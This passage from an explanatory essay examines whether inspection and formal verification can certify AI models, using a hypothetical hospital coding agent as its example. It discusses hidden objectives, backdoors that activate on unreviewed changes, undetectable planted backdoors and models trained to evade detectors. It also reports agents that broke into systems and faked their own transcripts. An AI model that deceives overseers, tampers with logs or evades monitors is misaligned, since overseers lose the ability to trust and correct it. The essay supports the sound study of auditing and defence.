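As a partial solution, Henry suggests that outsiders run a smaller public model on the same inputs and read its activations instead. This might show that a prompt looks like a test to language models in general, but it could not reveal a goal that only the original model has.

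An investigator with the original weights could do better, even months later, by running the same model on the saved transcript to reproduce its activations almost exactly. But if the agent had altered the transcript, the investigator would recompute activations for events that never happened. The hospital would therefore need a developer that keeps the exact weights of every version it supplies, and a log that the agent cannot edit.

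## Can a clean inspection show that a defect is absent?

Suppose an auditor has the exact weights of the hospital's agent, examines them for a month with every method described so far and finds no sign of a hidden objective. Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) warns against concluding that there isn't one. Inspection may be able to show that a model is misaligned, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that it isn't. Nobody knows whether an inspector would have to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% of it to rule out a mechanism for deception.

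The post responds to the hope, which Nanda once shared, that inspection would be the dependable method. A deceptive model can say whatever its testers want to hear, but faking its own internal computation seems much harder. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025) hoped that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically, whereas at present they can discover one only by trying. Nanda replies that people hold testing to a strict standard but forget to apply it to inspection. However, Nanda is not very confident that inspection will stay unreliable, partly because large numbers of AI systems might one day do the research or examine every feature in detail.

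Finding something may not settle the matter either. One reader of the post doubted that anyone could convince other people that a model was deceptive without evidence from its behaviour, and the blue team's accusations against sound models in the sandbagging game are a good reason for caution. But an alarm at least gives the auditor something specific to check, which a clean result doesn't. If a probe reacts whenever the hospital's agent edits the login program, an engineer can read that code and look for a backdoor.

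### How much a clean result is worth

The value of a clean result depends mostly on the inspector's sensitivity. In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 models (5%) have a hidden objective. An inspector with a sensitivity of 75% catches 375 of them and passes the other 125. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also passes 9,025 of the 9,500 sound models. Of the 9,150 models that pass, 125 (about 1.4%) have a hidden objective.

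In general, if π is the chance of a hidden objective before the inspection, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

P(hidden objective | clean result) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

For the inspector above, the chance that the defect is present after a clean inspection is 0.0125 / (0.0125 + 0.9025), or 1.4%. If the sensitivity is only 20%, the chance is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.9025), or 4.2%, so a month of work has barely lowered it from the original 5%. An alarm from the more sensitive inspector would have raised the chance from 5% to 44%.

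The table gives the chance that remains after a clean result, with a false-alarm rate of 5% throughout.

| Chance before the inspection | Sensitivity 20% | Sensitivity 75% | Sensitivity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.06% |
| 20% | 17.4% | 6.2% | 0.3% |

Nobody knows which row describes a real model, so some impressive statements convey almost no information. For example, Cooney and colleagues suggest that a safety argument might need to claim, with a probability of at least 95%, that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. In the middle row, a certifier could make this claim about a hidden objective before anybody had inspected the model. A certificate should therefore state the inspection's sensitivity as well as the final probability.

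For a clean inspection to lower the chance of a defect from 5% to 0.1%, it would need a sensitivity of about 98%. To demonstrate that sensitivity with 95% confidence, an inspector would have to catch every one of about 165 planted defects.

Even then, the certifier would know only how well the inspector finds defects like the planted ones. Suppose the inspector catches 99% of familiar defects, but there is a 10% chance that a real hidden objective would be of a kind it cannot detect. The chance of missing a hidden objective is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1, or about 11%. A clean result lowers the probability that the model has one from 5% to 0.6%, which is ten times the figure in the table. Almost all of that remaining risk comes from the kinds of objective the inspector cannot detect, so raising its sensitivity to familiar defects from 99% to 99.9% would make hardly any difference.

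There is good evidence that such blind spots exist. Measured success rates vary widely between kinds of planted defect, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that standard detectors often fail when researchers apply them to a different type of lie, particularly if the lie can't be identified from the transcript alone. Taylor adds in a personal note on *Loss of Oversight* that defects are usually much harder to catch when the model is unaware of them, as with an isolated backdoor. The hospital's agent might have a defect of this kind.

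### Activity that the tools leave unexplained

An inspection can miss a defect in the part of a model's activity that its tools don't capture. Researchers often report how much of the variation in activations their tool can reproduce. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a score of, say, 70% means that the tool has found most of what is there, using artificial activations whose features were all known in advance. The activations had 100 dimensions and were built from 3,200 features, with about 20 present at a time. The most common feature appeared in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000.

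All four types of sparse autoencoder tested reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were the most common ones. This is because researchers train autoencoders to reduce average error, and a feature that appears once in 300,000 activations contributes almost nothing to that error. If engineers review nearly all the agent's work, a feature for "nobody will read this change" would also be rare.

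The failure may depend on the autoencoder's design. When all 3,200 features were equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, while another recovered 3. Real activations may also be easier or harder to break down than artificial ones. Still, the experiment shows that a good reconstruction score can't be used to estimate sensitivity.

A reader of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* proposed avoiding this problem by running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the 0.1% that might contain the deception. The hospital would then use a program that somebody understood, and nobody would have to prove anything about the rest.

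The idea is clever, but current methods are far from good enough for it. Another reader knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of the small piece of a model it addressed. Even in the part that is understood, the exact strengths of the features could carry information that isn't in the labels and that nobody had noticed. Thousands of rules that each make sense could also combine to do something unexpected. The hospital would also have a much less capable agent, if Bushnaq's estimates of what is lost with an autoencoder are any guide.

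Some of the unexplained activity may have no human description. The experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much models use concepts that people lack, and how much this matters for oversight.

### Many explanations for one network

An inspector who explains a behaviour completely may have found only one of several explanations that fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations and check each one. One network computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and accept either.

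The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers first found 85 circuits that could each compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as simple logical steps. On average, about 536 interpretations were consistent with a circuit's activations, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate procedures and searching for neurons that might carry them out. Neurons counted as a match only if the network's output changed exactly as the procedure predicted whenever the researchers swapped in values from other inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each procedure, so even causal interventions did not single out one answer.

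Larger networks were more ambiguous: the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, so a language model that does thousands of things might be less ambiguous than these results suggest. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are much simpler than language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

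Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who only wants to predict and control the network can use any of the 45,000 explanations, because they all give the right output. A certifier can also accept many explanations if all of them support the certificate's claim. The danger is that the auditor finds a harmless explanation of how the hospital's agent writes login code, sees that it fits perfectly and stops looking, when another explanation fits equally well and says that the agent checks whether anyone will review the code. The auditor should therefore search for the most worrying explanation that fits, and then for an input on which its predictions differ from those of the harmless one.

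Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since an explanation shouldn't be rejected just for including one extra neuron. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal justification for every component an explanation leaves out. That would help a certifier, because an overlooked defect would be in the components left out.

### Features that change from run to run

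The auditor's list of features also depends partly on chance, because training an autoencoder starts from random numbers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only those numbers between runs. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. An auditor who sees nothing alarming in one list might therefore have seen an alarming feature in a list from another run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such a list is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not an exhaustive inventory of what the model uses.

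More recent work makes this look less serious. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and counted how often each feature reappeared. Many features appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group appeared in almost none. The unstable features mostly responded to superficial details such as fragments of words. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

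The unstable features pointed in different directions from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space. The researchers could also build a more stable list by pooling several runs and keeping the features that recurred, with no apparent loss of accuracy.

An auditor should therefore use more than one run. But Gerasimov and colleagues measured importance by average effect, and the unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones. A feature that matters only in the few changes that nobody reads could have a tiny average effect, so an auditor who kept only the recurring features might discard it.

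### Plausible features in untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a list of readable features is evidence that the auditor understands the model. As a control, they replaced the weights of Pythia, a family of public language models, with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the randomised model. A language model then described each feature and had to use the description to pick out the words that activated the feature.

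In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. A random network has learned nothing and can have no goals, so a high score can't show that the features reveal what a model has learned. Korznikov and colleagues found something similar when they trained autoencoders on a real model but kept some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on a standard test of how readable the features are, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

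The features found in trained models may still be real. Text has its own structure, and even a random network may preserve some of it. The features from random networks were mostly tied to one word or a few, whereas in trained models the features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The score did not capture this difference. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised networks. An auditor could run the same inspection on a scrambled copy of the hospital's agent and discount any evidence that appears equally in the original and the copy, since it cannot show what the agent learned.

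### The lack of confirmed deception

An auditor could avoid many of these problems with a detector that worked, even if nobody understood why. But to know that it works, somebody has to test it on models known to be deceiving people, and Smith and colleagues argued in November 2025 that no suitable examples existed. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) also points out that strategic deception involves a goal, which is much harder to establish than whether a statement is false.

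One example is a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which fooled the program checking its summaries. The model may have planned to fool the program, or it may have acquired a habit of using harsher words for some people, with no representation of anyone being fooled. A detector of strategic deception should flag the first case but not the second, and nobody can tell from the summaries which case this is.

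In another test, a user told Google's Gemma 3 27B that a correct answer would help build a weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A simple scoring rule would count this as a lie, although a model trying to mislead the user would be very unlikely to reveal that immediately afterward.

Researchers can get better labels in several ways, but each has a weakness. They can count only cases where a model's chain of thought states an intention to deceive, but a detector tested on those cases might be reacting to the written plan, which would make it useless on a model that didn't write one. They can plant a false belief or a secret in a model, but then they must show that the model holds it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of published models with planted behaviours and found limited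 evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. This makes a detector's results on those models hard to interpret, whether good or bad.

Smith and colleagues were more hopeful about deception "in the wild", where a model's actions can contradict its words. A much stronger example came later, when the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems faked parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI could make this example useful for testing by rerunning the saved episodes and letting outsiders try their detectors on the activations.

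Smith and colleagues think that deception should in principle be identifiable in AI systems, as it is in intelligent animals, and some results are encouraging. When Cooney and colleagues instructed 31 models to lie, all four of their detectors tended to do better on the more capable models. The probes had done badly on the models trained to lie, but a judge that read the chain of thought still did well, though it had an advantage because the researchers had used the chain of thought to choose the examples. They conclude that detectors may already be useful as one auditing tool among many, but are far from supporting confident claims about what a model believes.

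A developer may also try to hide a defect from the auditor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no feasible computation could detect, even with full access to the weights. Training a model until a detector stops flagging it may also teach the model to evade the detector without removing the defect.

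### Making a clean result more informative

In the UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 assessment, Taylor and colleagues call white-box methods "a promising backstop" that is not yet mature enough to make up for losses of oversight elsewhere. They identify more than twenty ways oversight, including internal inspection, could deteriorate. Simple tools such as linear probes are starting to enter production. Auditors use more advanced tools experimentally, but these are not ready for broad use where safety depends on them. Barez and colleagues list false confidence as a risk of the whole approach, because a guarantee based on partial understanding may fail without warning.

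These judgements apply to present tools, and a clean result is not inherently worthless. Doctors use negative tests to rule out diseases because they know how often each test misses the disease. There are several ways certifiers could get closer to doing the same with defects.

They could combine methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda called for a "portfolio" of different techniques that each add some confidence. Suppose three methods each have a sensitivity of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A clean result from one of them lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 5% to 2.7%. Clean results from all three lower it to 0.8% if their errors are independent, but only to 2.7% if they always make the same errors.

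Real methods will fall somewhere in between. A sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and a natural language autoencoder that all read the same layer may all miss a goal represented elsewhere, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Behavioural tests and internal inspection probably have fewer failures in common. In AuditBench, for example, a behavioural method exposed one model that no internal tool had helped to find. Compared with behavioural tests, inspection may also be more useful on commercial models than experiments suggest. A reader of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* pointed out that companies work much harder on what their models say than researchers do on theirs, so what a commercial model says may be a poorer guide to its internal state.

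Certifiers could also use planted defects to measure how well an inspection works on unfamiliar models. They would develop the inspection on one set of models, then test it on another set with defects and training methods that the inspection team had not seen. If the sensitivity fell from 80% to 30%, the lower figure would be the better one to use in the formula. It would still cover only defects that somebody had thought to plant, but it would be much less likely to overstate the inspection's sensitivity than a score on familiar defects.

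The most practical improvement is to certify narrower claims. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has already given up the goal of complete understanding and turned to narrower questions whose answers it can check, and a certifier could do the same. The hospital's certificate could claim that the agent writes the same quality of code whether or not it expects a review. The auditor can test that claim on pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the agent expects a review, and can swap activations between the two versions. The auditor can also train copies of the agent to write worse code when they expect no review, then measure how often the inspection catches the defect. The auditor doesn't have to determine what the agent believes, because a missing security check is visible in the code.

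Suppose the chance of this defect was 2% before the inspection, and the inspection detects it 95% of the time when it is present. A clean result lowers the chance to about 0.1%, which the hospital might well accept. But if there was also a 3% chance of some other hidden objective that the inspection cannot detect, the total chance of a hidden objective falls only from 5% to about 3.2%. The board would have good reason to let the agent's routine changes through with a lighter review, but almost no new evidence that the agent is free of hidden objectives of any kind.

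## What can be proved about a model from its weights?

A model that passes inspection may still have a defect that the inspector cannot detect. A proof would rule this out for everything it covers. In formal verification, someone states a property that a network should have on every input in a set, and a program tries to prove from the weights that the network has it. The set can be infinite and can include inputs that no tester would think of.

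Researchers most often verify local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. If x is the original input and ε is the largest change allowed to any of its numbers, the network is locally robust at x when

class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

For a photograph, ε might be a barely visible change in the brightness of each pixel.

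### Bounding a small network by hand

Suppose a tiny network reads two laboratory values, x₁ and x₂, and approves a prescription if its output y is above zero. It has two hidden units, a and b:

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂), b = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y = (a − b)/2.

For a patient with the values (3, 1), a is 4, b is 2 and y is 1, so the network approves. The hospital wants to know whether the network would still approve if each measurement were off by up to 0.4.

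The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each number through the network. Here x₁ lies between 2.6 and 3.4, and x₂ between 0.6 and 1.4, so a lies between 3.2 and 4.8, and b between 1.2 and 2.8. The output is therefore at least (3.2 − 2.8)/2 = 0.2 and at most (4.8 − 1.2)/2 = 1.8. Since 0.2 is above zero, this proves that the network approves for every pair of values in the range.

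The bounds are looser than necessary. For these inputs y always equals x₂, so its true range is 0.6 to 1.4. To get an output of 0.2, x₁ would have to be 2.6 in the formula for a and 3.4 in the formula for b. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for both units having the same x₁ as input.

In a deeper network, this error grows. Suppose the network also computes (a + b)/2, which equals x₁ here, and passes both results to another copy of itself. Each copy returns the values it received, so the final output is still x₂, but the bounds get wider.

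| Copies of the network | True range of the output | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.6 to 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 1.4 | −2.2 to 3.6 |

With two copies, the lower bound falls below zero, so the proof fails even though the network would still approve every time. A failed proof is therefore not evidence that a network is unsafe.

Better verifiers carry both formulas and numbers through the network. If a verifier records that a is x₁ + x₂ and b is x₁ − x₂, then x₁ cancels and it gets the exact range. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes one such method, based on shapes called zonotopes, and notes that verifiers usually limit the detail in these shapes to stay fast.

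Formulas help less when a unit's input z could be positive or negative, because max(0, z) is z in the first case and zero in the second. A verifier can split the problem into these two cases and bound each separately, but 30 such units can produce 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion.

### From aircraft to image classifiers

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a verifier that could handle networks of practical interest. They applied it to 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. One property they checked was that the network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Each network has only 300 hidden units and takes five numbers as input, but some proofs took days and others never finished. These networks are still a standard test, and verifiers in the latest annual competition had 116 seconds for each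 property, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

Katz and colleagues also proved that exact verification of such networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method for solving any NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, though finding one for any of these problems would provide one for all of them.

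One of the competition's tests shows why verification is so hard. It turns 3-SAT, an NP-complete logic problem, into a question about a network. The problem is to decide whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", is true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a hidden unit that computes max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 otherwise. With one such unit per clause, and others that reject values between 0 and 1, the network can produce a certain output exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that could quickly answer every question about networks could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

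Some researchers argued that certain verification problems must take exponential time, often by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so the results that assumed it have lost their support. But the refutation does not provide a polynomial-time method, and whether one exists (the question of P versus NP) remains open. Exact verification of large networks may still be too slow to be practical.

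In practice, verifiers do well on the problems researchers give them. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (about 94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. One set of networks has up to 68 million weights but only five input numbers, so the verifier has few dimensions to search. The competition's vision transformers, whose design is closer to a language model's, have fewer than 80,000 weights. Their creators made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and allowed each colour value to change by only one step out of 255.

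Developers can make proofs easier by training a network with verification in mind. One such image classifier in the competition classifies 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and the verifier could prove it robust on 66.0% of all test images. When the allowed change to each image was four times larger, the figures for a similar network were 57.2% and 35.5%. A hospital would be unlikely to accept such a large loss of ability in its coding agent for a proof about small changes to its inputs.

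Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the competition's 13 tools returned at least one result that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result, and the fourth-placed tool had 94. Ladner and colleagues would like to eventually require every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

### Proofs about parts of a language model

Nobody has verified a whole modern language model in this way, but researchers have begun to verify parts of small ones. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether a sparse autoencoder still rebuilds a model's activations accurately when somebody rewords the input. They replaced words with synonyms, recorded the resulting activations at each layer, and drew a set H around them. They then looked for the smallest δ for which they could prove that

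|hᵢ − ĥᵢ| ≤ δ for every activation h in H and every position i,

where ĥ is the autoencoder's copy of h.

On GPT-2, the gap between the activations and their copies grew in the later layers. Simulated attacks also found larger errors there, so the verifier's loose bounds were not the only cause. Retraining the autoencoder at one layer to make it easier to verify cut the provable δ by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 strongest features could be proved to stay among the strongest under rewording. Part of the problem is that GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next token in 21% of cases when one word was replaced by a synonym.

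To extend this to the whole model, the researchers would have to prove that every possible output of each layer falls inside the set they had verified for the next. Their sets are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at GPT-2's sixth layer. So far, the proofs apply only to the sets that the researchers built from sampled activations, not to every rewording of the original sentence.

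Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied two attention heads in GPT-2 that earlier researchers had found to detect repeated names. They tried to prove that each head would still attend most to the same token if every number in the input's embedding (its starting list of numbers) changed by up to 0.0005. They could prove this on all 60 test sentences for one head, but on only one sentence for the other. Two components that look alike on individual inputs can therefore differ greatly in how stable they are.

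But these changes are tiny. The researchers estimate that even a change two to four times as large covers only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the proof covers no sentence other than the original. For deeper layers, the result is not a complete proof, because the method estimates one source of error by sampling and multiplies that estimate by a safety factor.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

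Ordinary verifiers don't need to know how a network solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether knowing this would allow shorter proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

If a model's input is four numbers, each with 64 possible values, the obvious way to prove its accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, and each additional number in the input would multiply the number of cases by 64.

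The models use a simple method. Their one attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. Given 50, 49, 49 and 49, a model puts 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53%, of its attention on the 50, which is just enough to favour the right answer.

The researchers used the structure of these models to prove that if a model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the related inputs with four, which leaves far fewer cases to check. They shortened the proof again by using more of the explanation, for example that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

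| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use most of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is 16 times shorter than the second, but its guarantee is much lower. That guarantee would fall to 34.9% without a technique that relies on knowing which parts of the model barely vary.

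Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was generally better when the explanation matched the weights more closely. Researchers can therefore grade an explanation by the guarantee it helps prove, which is harder to game than a readability score. Méloux and colleagues found that many explanations can fit one network, but this method avoids that problem because a valid guarantee is true whichever explanation led to it.

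The short proofs guarantee less because they have to allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose a model has 100 small unexplained terms, each of which adds or subtracts 0.1. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel and their sum is typically about 1. But unless a proof rules out all the signs being the same, it has to allow for a sum of 10. With 10,000 terms, the typical sum is about 10 and the worst case is 1,000.

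Gross and colleagues call this "structureless" error and consider it a major obstacle. In one attempt, they simplified several parts of a model separately, and the combined worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, better interpretability tools would not solve the problem, because there would be no such explanation to find.

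Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to choose between rival explanations of networks that learn a type of abstract algebra. The paper's own explanation gave shorter proofs of better bounds than earlier explanations had. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied networks that do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. Earlier researchers could describe one layer of these networks only by listing its output for every input, which is impractical for larger networks.

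Another option is to change the model to make a proof easier. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces part of a model's attention with a readable program, so that a solver can check statements about the resulting circuit over a specified set of inputs. The method is not meant to verify an arbitrary language model from end to end.

Even a compact proof for the hospital's agent would have to prove the right property. A guarantee that 95.3% of the agent's changes are correct is far too weak to rule out a backdoor in 10 changes out of 10,000. The method can in principle bound the frequency of any precisely defined event, but the bound would have to be extremely tight to be useful here.

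### Estimating behaviour without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, now mostly pursues a less demanding goal. Its methods treat unexplained terms as random unless there is a reason not to, rather than assuming the worst about them. In the example with 100 terms, ARC would estimate the sum as 0 and usually be wrong by about 1. This estimate can be much more informative than a bound of 10, though it is not a guarantee.

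ARC is mainly interested in rare failures. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 clean trials cannot distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from zero. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested whether access to a model's internals allows better estimates. They used small transformers and asked how often each would choose a particular unlikely token on random inputs of a given type, such as computer code or Spanish text.

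Importance sampling methods search for inputs that make the token more likely, then correct for having favoured them. An input sampled 100 times as often as it would naturally occur is given a hundredth of the weight each time. Activation extrapolation methods fit a simple distribution to the model's activations and calculate how much of it lies in the region that would produce the token. They can give an estimate even if no sampled input produced the token.

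For two of the models, a constant guess had average error scores of 6.5 and 6.9, respectively. The better extrapolation method lowered these to 3.8 and 4.9, and the best importance sampling method lowered them to 2.2 and 3.2. Searching for inputs therefore worked better than reasoning from activations, which is disappointing for predicting failures that no search can trigger.

Importance sampling has a serious weakness for that purpose. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, the search often finds no input that produces them, and the estimate drops to zero. If the hospital's agent had a backdoor with an obscure trigger, the auditor could get an estimate of zero for the behaviour that matters most.

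ARC has since gone back to simpler networks to find methods that need no samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that calculates how a distribution of inputs changes as it passes through a network. For example, if a unit's input z follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average of max(0, z) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which can be calculated without running the network. At each layer until the output, the method updates the units' averages and variances, the relationships between units, and measures of how far each distribution departs from a bell curve.

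For networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions needed about 1,000 times less computation than random sampling to reach the same accuracy. With four hidden layers, they needed 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the most detailed versions started to do worse than sampling. The researchers' theory predicts that wider networks would restore the advantage.

The method did especially well on rare events. It estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. That many samples would usually include no examples of such an event. This is some of the best evidence so far that weights can reveal something that a feasible amount of testing would miss.

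However, these networks were untrained and had random weights. Training gives weights a structure that the method would have to account for, and the researchers think this will probably require the record of how training produced the weights. An auditor with only the finished model might not be able to use such a method. The same problem applies if somebody chose the weights to hide a backdoor.

ARC conjectures more broadly that, given this record, a method that analyses the weights can always do at least as well as random sampling. Wu and colleagues call this bold. If it is true, somebody could, for example, estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC says it hopes that good estimates for the most advanced models would expose deceptive behaviour during training. Its head, Paul Christiano, gives the work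 a 5% or 10% chance of succeeding "in a game-changing way", according to *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026).

ARC's methods also need a formal description of the inputs and the failure. That is easy to write when the inputs are random strings and the failure is outputting an unlikely token. For the hospital, someone would have to write down the distribution of all its future software requests and a formula that recognises a backdoor.

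### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that a safety guarantee needs a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification provided that the world model is accurate.

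For the hospital, the world model might describe how an order passes from the ward to the pharmacy and then the infusion pump. The specification might be that no patient receives more than the maximum dose of a drug. The verifier would then have to prove that the agent's changes can never cause a higher dose. The proof could be about the code the agent writes instead of the agent's weights. This is much easier because engineers already know how to verify some ordinary programs.

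The usual objection is that nobody can write a formal specification of "harmless". A dose below the maximum can still be the wrong dose, and a delay, a confusing screen or a leaked record may also harm a patient. Listing every harm in mathematical terms looks impossible. The world model can also be wrong. If nurses sometimes copy doses from a printout and the world model leaves this out, the proof will be valid but a patient may still receive too much.

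The formal version of an idea can cover much less than the idea itself, as a small example from the verification competition shows. Its creators wanted to prove that a filter for medical chatbots would classify a question the same way however it was worded. They made several rewordings of each question, used a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. A verifier can prove that the filter, a network with about 4,000 weights, gives the same answer everywhere in the box. But another rewording might fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

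One reply is that a guarantee does not need a general definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues treat a specification of everything people want as the far end of a range, and much narrower specifications can still be useful. For the aircraft networks, for example, five numbers are enough to describe a situation in which turning left would be dangerous. Another reply is that AI could help people draft specifications and search for cases they forgot. The system could also keep several world models and act only when all of them predict an acceptable result, although this would not protect against a danger missing from all of them.

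These replies are convincing for the hospital's dose limit but much less convincing for a hidden objective, because a verifier would have nothing to prove without a formal definition of an objective. A hospital could still limit the effects of a hidden objective by proving that no change the agent makes can send data outside the building or raise a dose above the limit.

### Proofs written by AI

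AI has started to reduce the labour this work takes. The runner-up in the 2026 verification competition, Vibecheck, is a program that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months, mostly by having Claude write the code. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results.

Ladner and Althoff used AI to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also came with a Lean proof. A proof that passes this check is valid no matter who wrote it, so the hospital's agent could write a proof about its own code, and the board could accept it without trusting the agent.

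The board would still have to trust that the agent had proved the right statement. Lean can confirm that a program never orders more than 10 milligrams, but not that 10 milligrams is the right limit or that the program measures in milligrams. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) therefore counts a certificate as valid only if it passes both Lean's check and a separate audit. Someone who knows the pharmacy would have to read the statement, and an agent with a hidden objective would have a reason to make it subtly too weak.

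Better AI provers might also find short proofs that people have missed. But they could not prove a property that a network lacks, and if Gross and colleagues are right about structureless error, some true properties have no short proof.

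## Does certification require understanding how a model works?

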